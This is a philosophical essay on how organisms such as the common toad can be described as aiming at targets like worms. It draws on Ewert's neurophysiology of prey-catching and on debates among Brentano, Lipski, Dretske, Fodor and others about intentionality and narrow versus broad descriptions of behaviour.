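# Attributing aims to organisms from their behaviour: the toad, the worm and sparse intentional description

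## Movement, aim and content: the question the toad raises

The common toad, *Bufo bufo*, lives on land and hunts small crawling animals such as worms, beetles and woodlice. When a worm comes into view, the toad turns towards it, walks up to it, fixes it with both eyes and snaps. It then swallows and wipes its mouth with its forelegs. Most people who watch this would say the toad was trying to catch the worm. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what makes such a remark correct. A toad has no language and probably no idea of what a worm is, and it will also turn and snap at a strip of dark card pulled past it lengthwise.

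At least three descriptions fit the episode. In terms of physiology, light falls on the toad's retina, nerve cells in its midbrain fire, and muscles in its legs, jaws and tongue contract. In terms of its aim, the toad goes for the worm. In terms of belief and desire, the toad believes there is food in front of it and wants to eat it.

The physiological description does not mention anything the toad is after. Souza Filho, in *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality*, points out that such a causal account is true of an organism whatever its surroundings. If something else replaced the worm and the whole garden but produced the same pattern of light on the retina, every statement about nerves and muscles would still be true. The description in terms of belief and desire, by contrast, attributes a great deal to the toad: a view of how things are, a wish, and some way of getting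 from these to a snap.

Describing the toad's snap by its aim commits us to more than a physiological description does and less than a psychological one, which makes it hard to justify. When a woman reaches for a cup, we naturally say that her movement has its aim because she wants coffee and believes there is coffee in the cup. If we don't credit the toad with wants and beliefs, we need another account of why its snap is aimed at something, and why that something is a worm.

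### Being about something

Philosophers call this directedness "intentionality". Franz Brentano introduced the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, reviving a medieval term. He held that every mental state has an object. For example, someone who judges affirms or denies something, and someone who loves, loves something. He also held that only mental states have objects in this way. In an appendix of 1911 he added that the thinker must exist but the thing thought of need not.

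The word "intentional" can mislead, because in everyday English doing something intentionally means doing it on purpose. Lipski (2016), in *Intentionality and Neuroscience*, traces the philosophical term to the Latin *intendere*, to aim at, and separates it from questions about agency. A fear of spiders has intentionality because it is a fear of something, even though people rarely choose to be afraid of spiders. An intention to go to the cinema also has intentionality, as do hopes, memories and regrets. Describing the toad's behaviour as directed at a worm therefore does not imply that the toad decided to snap.

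If only mental states can be directed at things, as Brentano held, then anyone who says that the toad is after the worm has already credited it with a mind, and describing the toad's aim is shorthand for describing its beliefs and desires. One reason to doubt Brentano's restriction, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, is that sentences are about things but are not mental states. The usual reply is that sentences get their meaning from the people who use them. It is less clear who could give the toad's snapping its direction. One candidate is the human observer. Lipski cites the philosopher John Searle's view that nature itself contains only causes, and that any function we find in an organism is relative to an observer. If Searle is right and aims depend on functions, then the aim belongs to our way of looking at the toad. Lipski rejects this, arguing that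 biology is a natural science and routinely describes functions.

### Content, concepts and attitudes

Explaining what the description by belief and desire adds requires several more terms. A state's semantic content is how it represents the world as being. The belief that today is sunny has the content that today is sunny. Its correctness condition is what must hold in the world for it to be true, here that the sun is out today. Correctness depends on the kind of state. Beliefs are true or false, perceptions are accurate or illusory, and desires are satisfied or unsatisfied.

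A mental state that has content can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses a piece of crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. Her visual state has the content that a cat is there, and since no cat is there, it misrepresents the street. Many philosophers think a state can represent something only if it is also capable of misrepresenting.

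A concept is a component of thought that applies to some things and not to others. The concept of a dog applies to all dogs, and a person who has it can think of a particular animal as a dog, wonder whether a fox is one, and believe that dogs bark. A propositional attitude is a mental state made up of an attitude, such as believing or hoping, and a content that can be stated in a "that" clause. For example, Marcia believes that the sun is shining. She could instead hope or fear that it is, which would change the attitude but not the content. We can report her belief in English or in French without changing its content, so the content is not a string of words.

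The description by belief and desire therefore attributes to the toad a propositional attitude with the content that there is food ahead and, on the usual view of such attitudes, the concept of food. The description by aim names only a thing in the world, and philosophers dispute whether it can do without content. Steiner (2019), in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, distinguishes being directed at an object from having content, two properties that writers often conflate. Some philosophers hold that nothing can be directed at an object without having content. A person who thinks about Venus always thinks of it in some particular way, for instance as the morning star, and on their view this is already content. Steiner argues instead that directedness is more basic. If he is right, a toad could be after a worm without representing it as anything. On his opponents' view, we have to find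 some content for the toad or give up the claim that it has an aim.

### Trigger and target

In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, the neurobiologist Ewert summarises research he began in the early 1960s. Toads treat a small dark shape, such as a strip of card, as prey when it moves in the direction of its own length, but not when it moves broadside on. Ewert says that the stimulus marks out a category of potential prey that includes beetles, woodlice and millipedes as well as worms.

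The trigger of the toad's behaviour is the set of detectable features that sets it off, here an elongated shape moving lengthwise. The target is the thing or outcome in the environment that the behaviour is directed towards. A live worm has the triggering features and is also what the toad is after, so there is little reason to distinguish trigger from target. The card has the same features but is not food, so when the toad snaps at it, the trigger is present but the target, if the target is prey, is missing.

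Two readings fit both what the toad did and what happened in its brain. Most of us want to say that it was after prey and made a mistake, because it got a piece of card. But it may have been after small shapes moving lengthwise, in which case it got what it was after and made no mistake. On this second reading, toads stay well fed because most such shapes in a garden happen to be edible.

According to Lipski, we can describe an organism as erring or being tricked only if we can specify the aim of its mechanism separately from the physical processes that carry it out. A description of the processes alone gives no standard by which anything that happens could count as an error. The claim that the toad was fooled therefore presupposes that prey is the target. It cannot by itself be evidence that prey is the target, so we need some other basis for identifying the target as prey.

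Egan's *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* reviews a long philosophical dispute over frogs, which snap at small things that cross their field of view. The parties agree that some state in the frog's brain represents whatever it has the natural function of detecting, but they disagree about whether that is a bug, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. Their dispute is about the content of an internal state, whereas the question of aim is about what the behaviour is directed at, and answering one need not answer the other. The word "target" can confuse the two. Robert Cummins uses it for the thing that a representation is applied to on a particular occasion, such as the paper in the example of the blowing paper. The target of the fooled toad's visual state would then be the card, although calling the snap a mistake implies that its target, in the sense of its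 aim, was prey.

### The substitution test

A traditional way of telling sentences about the mind from other sentences helps to show what kind of claim we make when we describe the toad by its aim. Suppose the worm in front of the toad is the longest worm in the garden. If the toad caught the worm, then it caught the longest worm in the garden, even if it didn't know the worm was the longest. Catching is a relation between two animals, and it holds however we refer to them.

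"Believes that" works differently. A report of a belief conveys how the believer thinks of the thing, so changing the name used for it can make a true report false. The *Intentionality* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, who believes that Hesperus is shining. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, but Ava thinks Phosphorus is a different planet and does not believe that Phosphorus is shining.

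A gardener may believe that there is a worm on the path without believing that there is an annelid there, because she has never learned that such worms are annelids. Her words and her other beliefs settle which of the two she believes. It is hard to think of anything a toad could do that would settle whether it believes that there is a worm ahead, or an annelid, or a meal, and this is one reason to hesitate over attributing beliefs to toads.

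The description by aim falls partly on each side. "The toad went for the worm" can work like "caught": if that worm was the longest in the garden, the toad went for the longest worm in the garden. But we can also say that the toad with the card was after a worm when no worm was there, much as we can truly say that Ponce de León searched for the fountain of youth. And in a garden where worms were the only small things that ever moved lengthwise, "worms" and "small things moving lengthwise" would pick out the same things, yet it would still seem to matter which phrase we used to name what the toad was after. So in some uses, talk of aims shares the logical peculiarities of talk about beliefs, even without a "that" clause.

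Failure of substitution is good evidence about how a sentence works, but not about what the toad is like, so it does not show that the toad has beliefs. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm proposed it as one of three marks of sentences about intentional states, and he took such sentences to support Brentano's view that only minds have intentionality. The marks are unreliable in both directions. Anyone who saw the French writer Romain Gary saw Émile Ajar, since Ajar was Gary's pen name. Substitution therefore works with "saw", even though seeing looks like a clear case of a state that is directed at something. Conversely, a compass indicates where the North Pole is, but even if polar bears live there, it does not follow that the compass indicates where polar bears live. Substitution fails here, yet nobody supposes that a compass has a mind.

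### Why philosophers study the toad

The toad's behaviour is simple, biologists know much of the mechanism behind it, and it is close to the point where attributing aims begins to look doubtful. Everyone in this debate accepts that a person's belief about London is about London. The disagreement, as Souza Filho sets it out, is about much simpler organisms. Paramecia, which are single-celled, swim away from light. Some theories imply that a paramecium represents the light, and critics reply that it merely reacts to it. Critics have also objected that if the conditions for intentionality are too easy to meet, saliva will count as representing the presence of food. Souza Filho thinks that intuition cannot settle which states are representations, because people's intuitions differ. He asks instead whether calling a state a representation explains anything that a complete account of the causes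 leaves out. He suggests that it explains why behaviour succeeds or fails, since success makes sense only relative to a result that the organism pursues.

Working on a simple animal also makes it easier to tie the argument to evidence. Egan observes that philosophers who discuss the frog and the fly have rarely bothered with the empirical facts. She praises the philosopher Karen Neander for working through the research on toads in detail, although she disagrees with some of Neander's conclusions. According to Egan, philosophers who want to fit the mind into the natural sciences also typically hope that understanding simple cases will eventually help explain human thought. But a good account of the toad might apply to little besides toads.

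What facts about the toad or its surroundings would make its target prey rather than a moving shape? The answer might lie in how the toad's behaviour varies as the worm moves, or in why toads came to have such a mechanism. A separate question is whether an animal can have a target without having any concept of it. If it can, we can give a sparse intentional description of the animal without attributing beliefs to it. That description might explain the snap or only redescribe it. Lipski notes that people describe thermostats and robots in much the same way, so unless there is a reason to exclude such devices, whatever justifies the description of the toad must apply to them too.

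## What the toad does, and the mechanism behind it

### The prey-catching sequence

A toad catches prey by turning towards it, walking up to it and snapping. It corrects its aim more between these movements than during them. Ewert (1974, *The Neural Basis of Visually Guided Behavior*) moved objects in a circle round toads, which kept the object in the centre of their view by making a series of separate turns. If the object has moved on by the end of a turn, the toad turns again. Each turn is ballistic, as is the snap, meaning that the toad sets the direction beforehand and does not adjust it during the movement.

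The toad wipes its mouth at the end whether or not it has caught anything. Ewert implanted an electrode in the optic tectum, a visual centre in the roof of the midbrain, and passed a current through it. The toad turned, snapped and wiped its mouth, although it had caught nothing.

A drug can separate the early steps of the sequence from the snap. In *Apomorphine Alters Prey-Catching Patterns in the Common Toad*, Glagow and Ewert (1999) injected toads with apomorphine, which acts like the brain chemical dopamine. Toads that had been pursuing prey then sat still and waited for it. At a dose of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, they mostly stopped turning towards a moving bar but snapped at it more often than before. A toad can therefore snap without first turning or walking, as long as the prey comes within reach, so the sequence is not a chain in which each step sets off the next.

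### Experiments with cardboard prey

To find out what triggers the sequence, Ewert put a toad in a glass cylinder and moved a piece of black cardboard round it against a white background. The cardboard moved at a constant speed, seven centimetres from the toad. He counted how many times per minute the toad turned towards it.

Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, explain why this count is a useful measure. If a toad keeps up with the circling object, then

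R × T = c

where R is the number of turns per minute, T is the average angle of a turn and c is the speed of the object in degrees per minute. An object moving at 20 degrees per second covers 1,200 degrees in a minute, so a toad that followed it in turns of 40 degrees would turn 30 times. A toad that reacted sooner, after the object had moved only 30 degrees, would turn 40 times. Ewert and colleagues treat the count as an index of how likely the toad is to take the object for prey.

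They tested 20 toads with strips of different lengths. Each series began with a square 2.5 millimetres across, which only just interests a toad. They then made the square 2, 4, 8 and 10 times longer in one direction, keeping the other side the same. The toads turned more often, up to a limit, as the strip got longer in the direction of movement, but less and less often as it got longer across that direction.

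The toads Ewert tested preferred squares with sides of five to ten millimetres. They turned away from squares that took up more than 30 degrees of their view, which is nearly four centimetres at the testing distance.

Ewert calls a strip that moves along its own length the "worm configuration" and a strip that moves at right angles to its length the "anti-worm configuration". A horizontal strip is therefore in the worm configuration when it moves sideways and in the anti-worm configuration when it moves up or down. The toads prefer the worm configuration whether the strip moves horizontally or vertically, so they are not simply responding to horizontal strips.

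Ewert found that toads also treated a row of small separate squares, moving one behind another, as prey. Adding an upright piece to a horizontal strip, to make an L, weakened the response. Toads responded most to objects moving at 20 to 30 degrees per second and usually ignored objects that stood still.

When a black strip moves lengthwise against a white background, toads snap at its front end, where a worm's head would be. When Ewert used a white strip on black, they snapped at the rear end and usually missed. He proposed that toads aim at the place where the view suddenly darkens, which is the front edge of a moving black strip but the rear edge of a white one. Aiming this way would bring the tongue to the head of most natural prey.

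### Whether toads fear the crosswise strip

Accounts of these experiments differ on whether toads ignore the crosswise strip or take it for an enemy, and Ewert's wording allows both readings. In 1974 he wrote that extension across the direction of movement means "not prey" or "enemy". In a later summary, he described strips as changing gradually from prey to threat as their crosswise side gets longer.

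The toads' behaviour supports the weaker description. Glagow and Ewert report that undrugged toads made no motor response to a bar 28 millimetres high and 4 millimetres wide moving broadside on. The same bar moving lengthwise made them turn and snap. In the 1974 experiments, large squares did make toads retreat. A shallow U shape, made by adding an upright at each end of a horizontal strip, first suppressed prey-catching and then also caused escape.

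The case for fear is more indirect. Ewert found cells in the pretectum, a region just in front of the tectum, that respond to large objects and to crosswise edges. Electrically stimulating that region makes toads avoid or flee. He also describes a toad that stayed motionless before the crosswise strip as if frozen. A toad that keeps still may be wary, since many animals freeze when they detect a predator, but it may also have no interest in the strip, and a count of turns cannot distinguish the two. The safest statement is that toads neither treat a crosswise strip of this size as prey nor flee from it.

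### From the eye to the tongue

The search for the cells behind this behaviour began with frogs. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported recordings from the fibres that run from a frog's eye to its brain, and suggested that one type of retinal cell detects bugs. The German physiologists Otto-Joachim Grüsser and Ursula Grüsser-Cornehls later measured these cells in detail and rejected the idea. They also found no cells in the tectum that could recognise prey. Ewert attributes his own success partly to studying the common toad, which distinguishes the two strip movements most sharply of the species he compared, while water frogs do so least.

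Ewert recorded from three types of cell in the toad's retina. Each responds to movement in a small round patch of the view, about 4 degrees wide for the first type, 8 for the second and 12 to 15 for the third. Movement in the ring around the patch suppresses the response. These cells fire no faster when a small square is extended into a lengthwise strip. They also fire almost equally for a square and for a crosswise bar of the same height, although the toad pursues only the square. Most of the sorting must therefore happen beyond the retina.

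Nerve fibres from each eye cross to the opposite side of the brain, where most end in the tectum and others in the thalamus and pretectum. The surface of the tectum forms a map of the toad's view. When Ewert stimulated a point on the tectum, the toad always turned towards the corresponding part of its surroundings.

Ewert and colleagues plotted how strongly each type of cell at each stage fired as the strip grew longer, did the same for the toads' turning, and calculated how closely the two curves matched. A value of 1 means the curves have the same shape, and 0 means they are unrelated.

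| Type of cell | Location | Cells recorded | Match for crosswise strips | Match for lengthwise strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| R3 | Retina | 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R4 | Retina | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| TH3 | Thalamus and pretectum | 21 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| T5.1 | Tectum | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| T5.2 | Tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Only the crosswise strips separate the cell types, and the T5.2 cells' responses to them come closest to the behaviour of the whole animal. The comparison is limited because each curve rests on only five strip lengths. Ewert and colleagues also recorded from paralysed toads and used slower, more distant strips than in the behavioural tests, although they found that neither the speed nor the distance changed the general pattern.

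Ewert explains the selectivity of the T5.2 cells by two opposing inputs, an explanation that doesn't require any cell to store a picture of a worm. T5.1 cells, which respond to extension in the direction of movement, excite the T5.2 cells. TH3 cells, which respond to large objects and to extension across the direction of movement, inhibit them. A lengthwise strip produces a lot of excitation and little inhibition, so the T5.2 cells fire strongly. A crosswise strip has the opposite effect. Both inputs increase as a square grows, but past a certain size inhibition exceeds excitation.

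The T5.2 cells send fibres to the part of the hindbrain that controls the jaw and tongue. Ewert later recorded from these cells in toads that were free to move. When a strip in the worm configuration entered the part of the toad's view that one cell covered, the cell's firing rose rapidly, and the toad began to turn shortly after the peak. Another cell, which covered the area straight ahead, fired briskly just before the toad snapped and stopped firing during the snap. The crosswise strip produced only one or two impulses, and the toad did not move.

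### Why Ewert does not call them worm detectors

Ewert prefers to call the T5.2 cells "prey detectors" because their firing measures the probability that an object is prey. He rejects the name "worm detectors" because the cells, like the toad itself, respond preferentially but not exclusively to wormlike objects.

The 1978 paper makes the same point by grading how narrowly a cell responds. A cell may be sensitive to a shape, selective for it, or specific to it, meaning it responds to nothing else. Ewert and colleagues found that T5.2 cells were selective, but they found no cell of any type that was specific. They add that the cells may respond to other properties that nobody had yet measured.

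Ewert defines prey as whatever toads turn towards in his experiments, and they turn towards cardboard. In his sense, a cell that fires at a lengthwise strip of card has correctly detected prey. The name "prey detector" therefore doesn't show whether the toad's state represents food or a moving shape.

Ewert thinks that it takes more than one cell to make the toad snap. Each T5.2 cell covers a patch of the view about 25 degrees wide, far too coarse to direct the tongue. He suggests that neighbouring cells with overlapping patches together locate the prey, and that several other types of cell help choose the movement.

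### Removing parts of the circuit

Recordings show that T5.2 cells fire before the toad moves, but they do not show that the movement depends on them. Electrical stimulation of the tectum provides slightly stronger evidence, since a current in the layer that contains these cells produces prey-catching. But the current excites everything near the electrode, so this does not show that the T5.2 cells are responsible.

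Lipski writes that toads fail to direct their prey-catching specifically at wormlike objects once these cells have been removed, which would be stronger evidence, and he credits the finding to Ewert's group. But in the experiments Ewert himself describes, he destroyed part of the pretectum and left the T5.2 cells in place. In one toad, he recorded from the same T5.2 cell before and after the damage. The cell hardly fired at the crosswise strip before the damage, but afterwards it fired a strong burst, and the toad turned towards the strip as though it were prey.

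Damage to the pretectum thus removes the normal inhibition of the T5.2 cells. Ewert reports that every moving object then sets off prey-catching, and that the toad no longer escapes from anything. Toads whose thalamus he had removed behaved similarly and turned even towards objects that would normally signal danger.

Lipski is right that the toads stop directing their behaviour specifically at wormlike objects, but he is wrong about what the experimenter removed. If losing the T5.2 cells had abolished the preference, that would be evidence that toads need those cells to catch prey. The experiment instead shows that the toad's selectivity depends on inhibition from the pretectum. It supports Ewert's account in a different way, because the T5.2 cells and the toad lost their selectivity together.

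### Hunting in zebrafish larvae

Biologists can now do something close to the experiment Lipski describes, though in a fish. Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so a microscope can follow their brain activity while they hunt, and a laser can destroy chosen cells without surgery. Muto, Lal and colleagues (2017), in *Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection*, studied larvae four to six days old that had never eaten. At this age larvae begin to hunt paramecia, which they locate mainly by sight. A larva starts a hunt by turning both eyes inwards, towards the prey.

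Muto and colleagues found a group of cells in the pretectum that became active when a paramecium came near. A moving spot on a small screen also activated them, so they did not need smell or any other sign of a living animal. They responded most strongly to a spot 2.4 degrees across moving at 100 degrees per second. In most natural hunts, the paramecium had about this apparent size and speed when the larva began its attack.

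When the researchers destroyed these cells with a laser, the larvae stopped catching prey, even if the damage was only on one side. They still swam normally, and their eyes still followed a moving background. Destroying a similar number of cells in the part of the brain that handles smell made no difference to hunting. These controls make it unlikely that the treatment had blinded or weakened the larvae.

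The team also traced a connection from the pretectal cells to a region of the hypothalamus that controls feeding. This region became active when prey approached, and more so after the larva swallowed it. When a toxin blocked this region's output, larvae ate fewer paramecia but still turned their eyes inwards about as much as usual. Muto and colleagues propose that the pathway turns the sight of food into a motivation to eat.

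The pretectum seems to do opposite things in the two animals. Toads with a damaged pretectum try to catch almost anything that moves, whereas zebrafish larvae without these pretectal cells catch nothing. Muto and colleagues suggest that the experimenters may have damaged different parts of the region, or that its function diverged in evolution. The zebrafish result therefore cannot replace the missing experiment on T5.2 cells. It does show that a second animal, with a different arrangement of cells, begins to hunt in response to a few simple features such as size and speed.

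### How flexible the behaviour is

Other findings suggest that the toad is more complicated than a machine with a single switch. One is that toads respond to an object's real size, an ability psychologists call size constancy. Ewert found this by varying the distance of his cardboard squares. A nearby beetle and a much larger animal further off can cast images of the same size on the retina, so toads that went by image size would often attack animals too big to swallow.

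Ewert found that in freely moving toads, cells in the tectum also respond to an object's real size, while cells in the retina respond to the size of its image. In paralysed toads, the tectal cells respond to image size too. One possible reason is that a paralysed toad can no longer use movement to judge distance. Size constancy requires judging distance, which toads can do with one eye. The cues Ewert lists include the focusing of the lens and the way near objects shift across the view when the animal moves. In the 1970s Thomas Collett fitted toads with lenses and prisms and found that those using both eyes relied mainly on the difference between the two views.

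A toad that sees a worm behind a fence may also walk round the end of the fence, even though this at first takes it away from the worm. Collett found that the toad's choice of route depends on how far away the worm and the fence are. David Ingle, who studied the same behaviour in frogs and toads, proposed that cells in the pretectum that respond to stationary barriers suppress the part of the tectal map that the fence covers. The strongest remaining activity would then lie just beyond the end of the fence, and the animal would head there. Toads with pretectal damage walk into the barrier, as this proposal predicts. If Ingle is right, the tectal map and this inhibition are enough to produce a detour without a plan of the route.

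The toad's response depends on its internal state as well as on what it sees. In toads that have eaten their fill, T5.2 cells respond very weakly to a wormlike strip. Ewert and colleagues note that prey-catching stops during the spring mating season, when males turn towards females instead. Even a hungry toad is sometimes inattentive. Ewert found that its T5.2 cells then still distinguish faintly between the two strips, but the toad does nothing. Stimulating the striatum, a region of the forebrain, made an inattentive toad respond to prey. The same stimulation had no such effect when no prey was in view, so the striatum seems to regulate the toad's readiness to hunt without starting the hunt.

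Toads do not have to learn to prefer the worm configuration. Ewert reports that tadpoles, which eat plants, lack the preference, and that young toads have it after metamorphosis even if they have never caught prey. He originally chose toads partly because they are hard to train. Yet experience does change what they will attack:

- Toads soon stop responding to a wormlike dummy that passes them again and again. If Ewert then showed them a dummy of the same size with different markings, they often responded at full strength. They can evidently see differences between wormlike objects that they otherwise ignore.
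- Toads that regularly receive mealworms from a person's hand begin to treat large moving objects, including the hand, as prey. When Ewert's group inactivated a part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian hippocampus, the toads lost what they had learned and their original preference returned.
- Toads that have been stung while eating bees learn to refuse them. In experiments around 1960, Jane and Lincoln Brower found that toads with experience of bumblebees also refused harmless flies that resemble bumblebees.

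Learning can thus widen or narrow the range of objects that set off the sequence. The stung toads are especially informative, because a bumblebee still has the size and movement of prey. The result of an earlier snap changed their behaviour.

There is much less evidence that frogs and toads can learn where to direct a snap. In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry turned frogs' eyes upside down in their sockets. The frogs then struck downwards at a fly above their heads and upwards at a fly below. Sperry saw the same errors when he also cut the optic nerve and let it grow back, which suggested that each fibre had returned to its original place in the brain. A normal frog that misses a fly can turn and strike again because the fly's image has moved to a new place on its retina. Sperry's frogs could do this too, but they made the same error with every new strike and did not improve with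 practice.

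## Describing a movement by its target

A description by target relates a movement to something outside the body, as in "the frog struck at a fly" or "the toad snapped at the worm". A description confined to the frog's body would list which muscles contracted, how far the head tilted and how fast the tongue came out. Sperry's frogs with rotated eyes made normal strikes in the wrong direction, and every item on that list could be the same in a successful strike at a fly somewhere else. We therefore cannot say what was wrong with their strikes without mentioning the fly.

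### Two ways of sorting movements

The two kinds of description group movements differently. A toad that turns 40 degrees left for one worm and 20 degrees right for another has made two different bodily movements, but both times it turned towards a worm. Premack and Premack (1997) recall a more drastic case in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*. A rat that has learned to swim through a flooded maze will run through the same maze once someone drains it. Swimming and running use the limbs differently, so the rat cannot have learned only a series of movements. Premack and Premack say this was a serious problem for behaviourists, who thought the animal had associated particular movements with the maze.

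One movement can also have different targets. A male toad may turn 40 degrees towards a female in the mating season and 40 degrees towards a beetle a month later. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, compares a woman fleeing a charging rhinoceros with a woman trying to win an Olympic sprint, whose legs might move in the same way. Since movements and targets do not match one to one, no list of bodily movements alone will pick out all and only the cases of going for a worm.

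A movement also has many effects that are not its goal. Butterfill (2021), in *Goals and Targets*, imagines swinging a little girl round, which makes her laugh and breaks a vase. Only the laugh was the goal of the movement. Butterfill uses "target" for the thing an action is directed towards and "goal" for the whole outcome, including what happens to that thing. In these terms, the worm is the toad's target, and catching it is the goal.

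The adult's intentions seem to explain why the laugh was a goal and the broken vase was not. But Brozzo, in *Ascribing Proto-Intentions*, denies that a movement directed at an outcome always requires a mental state that represents the outcome. A mechanical arm can move to pick up a teacup without such a state. The arm's designers presumably had one, though, so the example doesn't show that a movement can have an aim without any mind being involved.

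### Lipski's dominoes

Perhaps we could find the toad's aim by following the causes of its snap in enough detail. Lipski argues that we could not, by comparing the toad's nervous system to a row of dominoes. The argument has six steps:

1. A complete account of the toad's nervous system would show how a shape moving lengthwise leads, by physical laws, to the contraction of certain muscles.
2. A row of falling dominoes is also a causal chain. Someone who measured a domino's fall precisely enough could work out the force and angle of the original push, so the fall carries information about the push.
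3. But the falling domino does not represent the push.
4. A causal chain can therefore be complete, and carry information about how it began, without any part of it being about its first cause.
5. The account of the toad's nerves and muscles describes a chain of this kind. Nothing in it implies that the toad's neural activity is about a worm or that the snap is aimed at one.
6. We can describe the chain in those terms once we assign the mechanism a purpose that involves the object, such as catching prey.

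The third step relies on intuition. Some philosophers might reply that the domino does represent the push, in a very weak sense. But then activity in the toad's brain would equally represent the light on its retina and every other earlier event we could reconstruct from that activity. That sense of "represent" would not help us say which of these the toad was aiming at.

Lipski thinks we need facts to justify the purpose we assign to the toad in the last step, and he looks for them in the toad's evolution or learning. He compares being a representation to being a cure. A herb cures people because of its chemistry, but a description of the chemistry alone leaves out that it is a cure, because that depends on its effects on sick people. A mechanism's purpose can similarly depend on how it is related to other things. If a householder sets up dominoes behind the front door so that the last one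 rings a bell when a burglar comes in, the dominoes fall by the same laws as any others, but they now have the job of detecting burglars.

We cannot tell from the argument which purpose to assign. Lipski writes that the chain acquires an aim if its purpose is "being sensitive to the object which reliably starts the causal chain". In the toad's case, any small shape moving lengthwise reliably starts the chain, so the shape could be the target on this wording. Lipski then says that the target is actual prey, but for that he needs the toad's evolutionary history as well as the dominoes.

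The comparison with dominoes also suits content better than aim, because it concerns whether a state is about its cause, and a snap is aimed at something the toad has yet to reach. The toad's movement depends on where the worm is, whereas the last domino in a row falls in the same place wherever the person who pushed the first one was standing.

### Where the toad would have turned

Christopher Peacocke made this kind of dependence central in *Externalist Explanation* (1993). He argued that some of the facts we want to explain about behaviour are relational, meaning they concern a movement's relation to something in the environment. We can recognise such facts by asking where the animal would have moved if the object had been somewhere else.

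Suppose a worm is 40 degrees to a toad's left and the toad turns to face it. We could explain why the toad turned 40 degrees left, or why it turned towards the worm. If the worm had been 20 degrees to the right, the toad would have turned 20 degrees right. Its movement and the nerve activity that explains it would have been different, but it would still have turned towards the worm. To explain why the toad turns towards the worm in both cases, we need to explain how its state and movement depend on the worm's position.

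A neuroscientist could offer the map in the toad's tectum as this account, since it explains which cells fire and which way the toad turns for every position of the worm. But this explanation includes the worm's position as well as the toad's body, so it supports Peacocke's claim that the fact to be explained is relational.

It is less clear whether the states inside the toad must also be described by their relation to the worm. Egan, in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999), criticises arguments that psychology must classify inner states by their relations to the environment because it explains behaviour described in terms of the environment. Egan argues that states we identify without mentioning what they represent can still be central to explaining states that do represent things. Similarly, we might explain why the toad turns towards the worm by combining a purely internal description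 of its brain with the worm's position. We could then describe the movement by its relation to the worm without classifying the brain state that way.

### Behaviour as a process

Both descriptions so far treat the toad's behaviour as a movement. Lalor summarises a different view from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who identifies behaviour with an internal event's causing a movement, rather than with the event or the movement alone. For the toad, the event might be a burst of firing in its T5.2 cells and the movement the snap. If someone picks up a toad and turns it to the left, its body moves, but no event inside the toad causes the movement, so on Dretske's view the turn is not the toad's behaviour.

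This view lets us ask why A causes B at all, as well as what caused B on a particular occasion. Firing in these cells could in principle have made toads flee. Dretske thinks evolution or the individual animal's learning explains why A causes B. For example, a state that indicates danger may come to control running away because it indicates danger. Two animals could therefore have the same inner events and movements but behave differently, because their inner events came to control those movements for different reasons.

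*Narrow Content and Wide Psychology* also treats behaviour as a process that includes its inner cause, but describes that cause by its intentional content. This works well enough for a person who reaches for a cup because she believes there is coffee in it. Applying it to the toad would mean assuming that the toad has a state with content, which is one of the things in dispute. Dretske's general idea doesn't require that assumption, since an experimenter can use an electrode to identify the firing of the T5.2 cells.

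### The case for staying inside the body

Other philosophers think that causes inside the body are enough to explain behaviour. The dispute is usually about the content of thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines narrow content as content that does not depend on an individual's environment, whereas broad content depends partly on it. We can distinguish descriptions of behaviour in a similar way. A narrow description of the toad's movement is that it opened its mouth and flicked out its tongue, and a broad description of the same movement is that it snapped at a worm.

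Jerry Fodor argued for the narrow side in the 1980s. A worm can affect a toad's muscles only through the toad's nerves, so if the nerves were in the same state without a worm, the muscles would contract in the same way. Lalor gives the example of a shopkeeper who accepts a genuine 20-dollar note because of how it looks and would accept a good forgery for the same reason, so where the note was printed makes no difference to the sale. Colin McGinn similarly argues that thoughts move the body through its motor system, which does not need to respond to the distant things the thoughts are about.

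Fodor accepted that relational properties can make a causal difference. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he gave the example of being a planet, which depends on a body's relation to a star but affects the path it takes and what it can collide with. He objected that the relations which fix broad content make no comparable difference to what a mental state can cause. On this view, describing a snap by its target is a convenient way to report what happened, but it does not help explain the movement. Carruthers, in *Content for psychology*, also finds the case for broad content in psychology weak, but accepts that it is useful for some everyday purposes.

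Dretske concedes part of this, accepting that on any one occasion an inner event with the same physical properties but no meaning would produce the same movement. Lalor thinks he concedes too much, because whether two things have the same causal powers depends on how we classify their effects. He imagines a man called Thrifty Theo who wants to buy charcoal briquettes. Theo might look in the telephone directory or ask a friend, and he might walk or drive to the shop. These actions have little in common as bodily movements, but they all tend to end with Theo owning briquettes. The regularity only appears if we describe his behaviour in relation to briquettes. The directory and the dealer affect Theo by ordinary physical means, so nothing acts on him mysteriously from a distance.

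Lalor's example is stronger for Theo than for a toad. Theo need not know what briquettes are made of because he can rely on a dealer who does, and how his community uses the word helps determine what he wants. A toad has no experts to consult. But its turns, approaches and detours also share a tendency to bring it to its prey, which a list of muscle contractions does not reveal. Fodor could reply that each movement still has a complete cause inside the toad. He would be right about each movement, but we may still need to explain what the movements have in common.

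### Two toads

These views differ over a hypothetical case of two toads that are identical down to the last nerve cell. A worm crawls past one, and an experimenter pulls a strip of card past the other. The card matches the worm so well that the same pattern of light falls on both toads' retinas. The same cells fire in both brains, and both toads snap with the same movement of the jaw and tongue.

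Fodor's view is most persuasive here. The second toad snapped in the same way without a worm, so the worm's presence does not explain why the first toad's tongue came out. Only the first toad got a meal, but we can explain this by mentioning the worm and the card, without supposing that the toads behaved differently.

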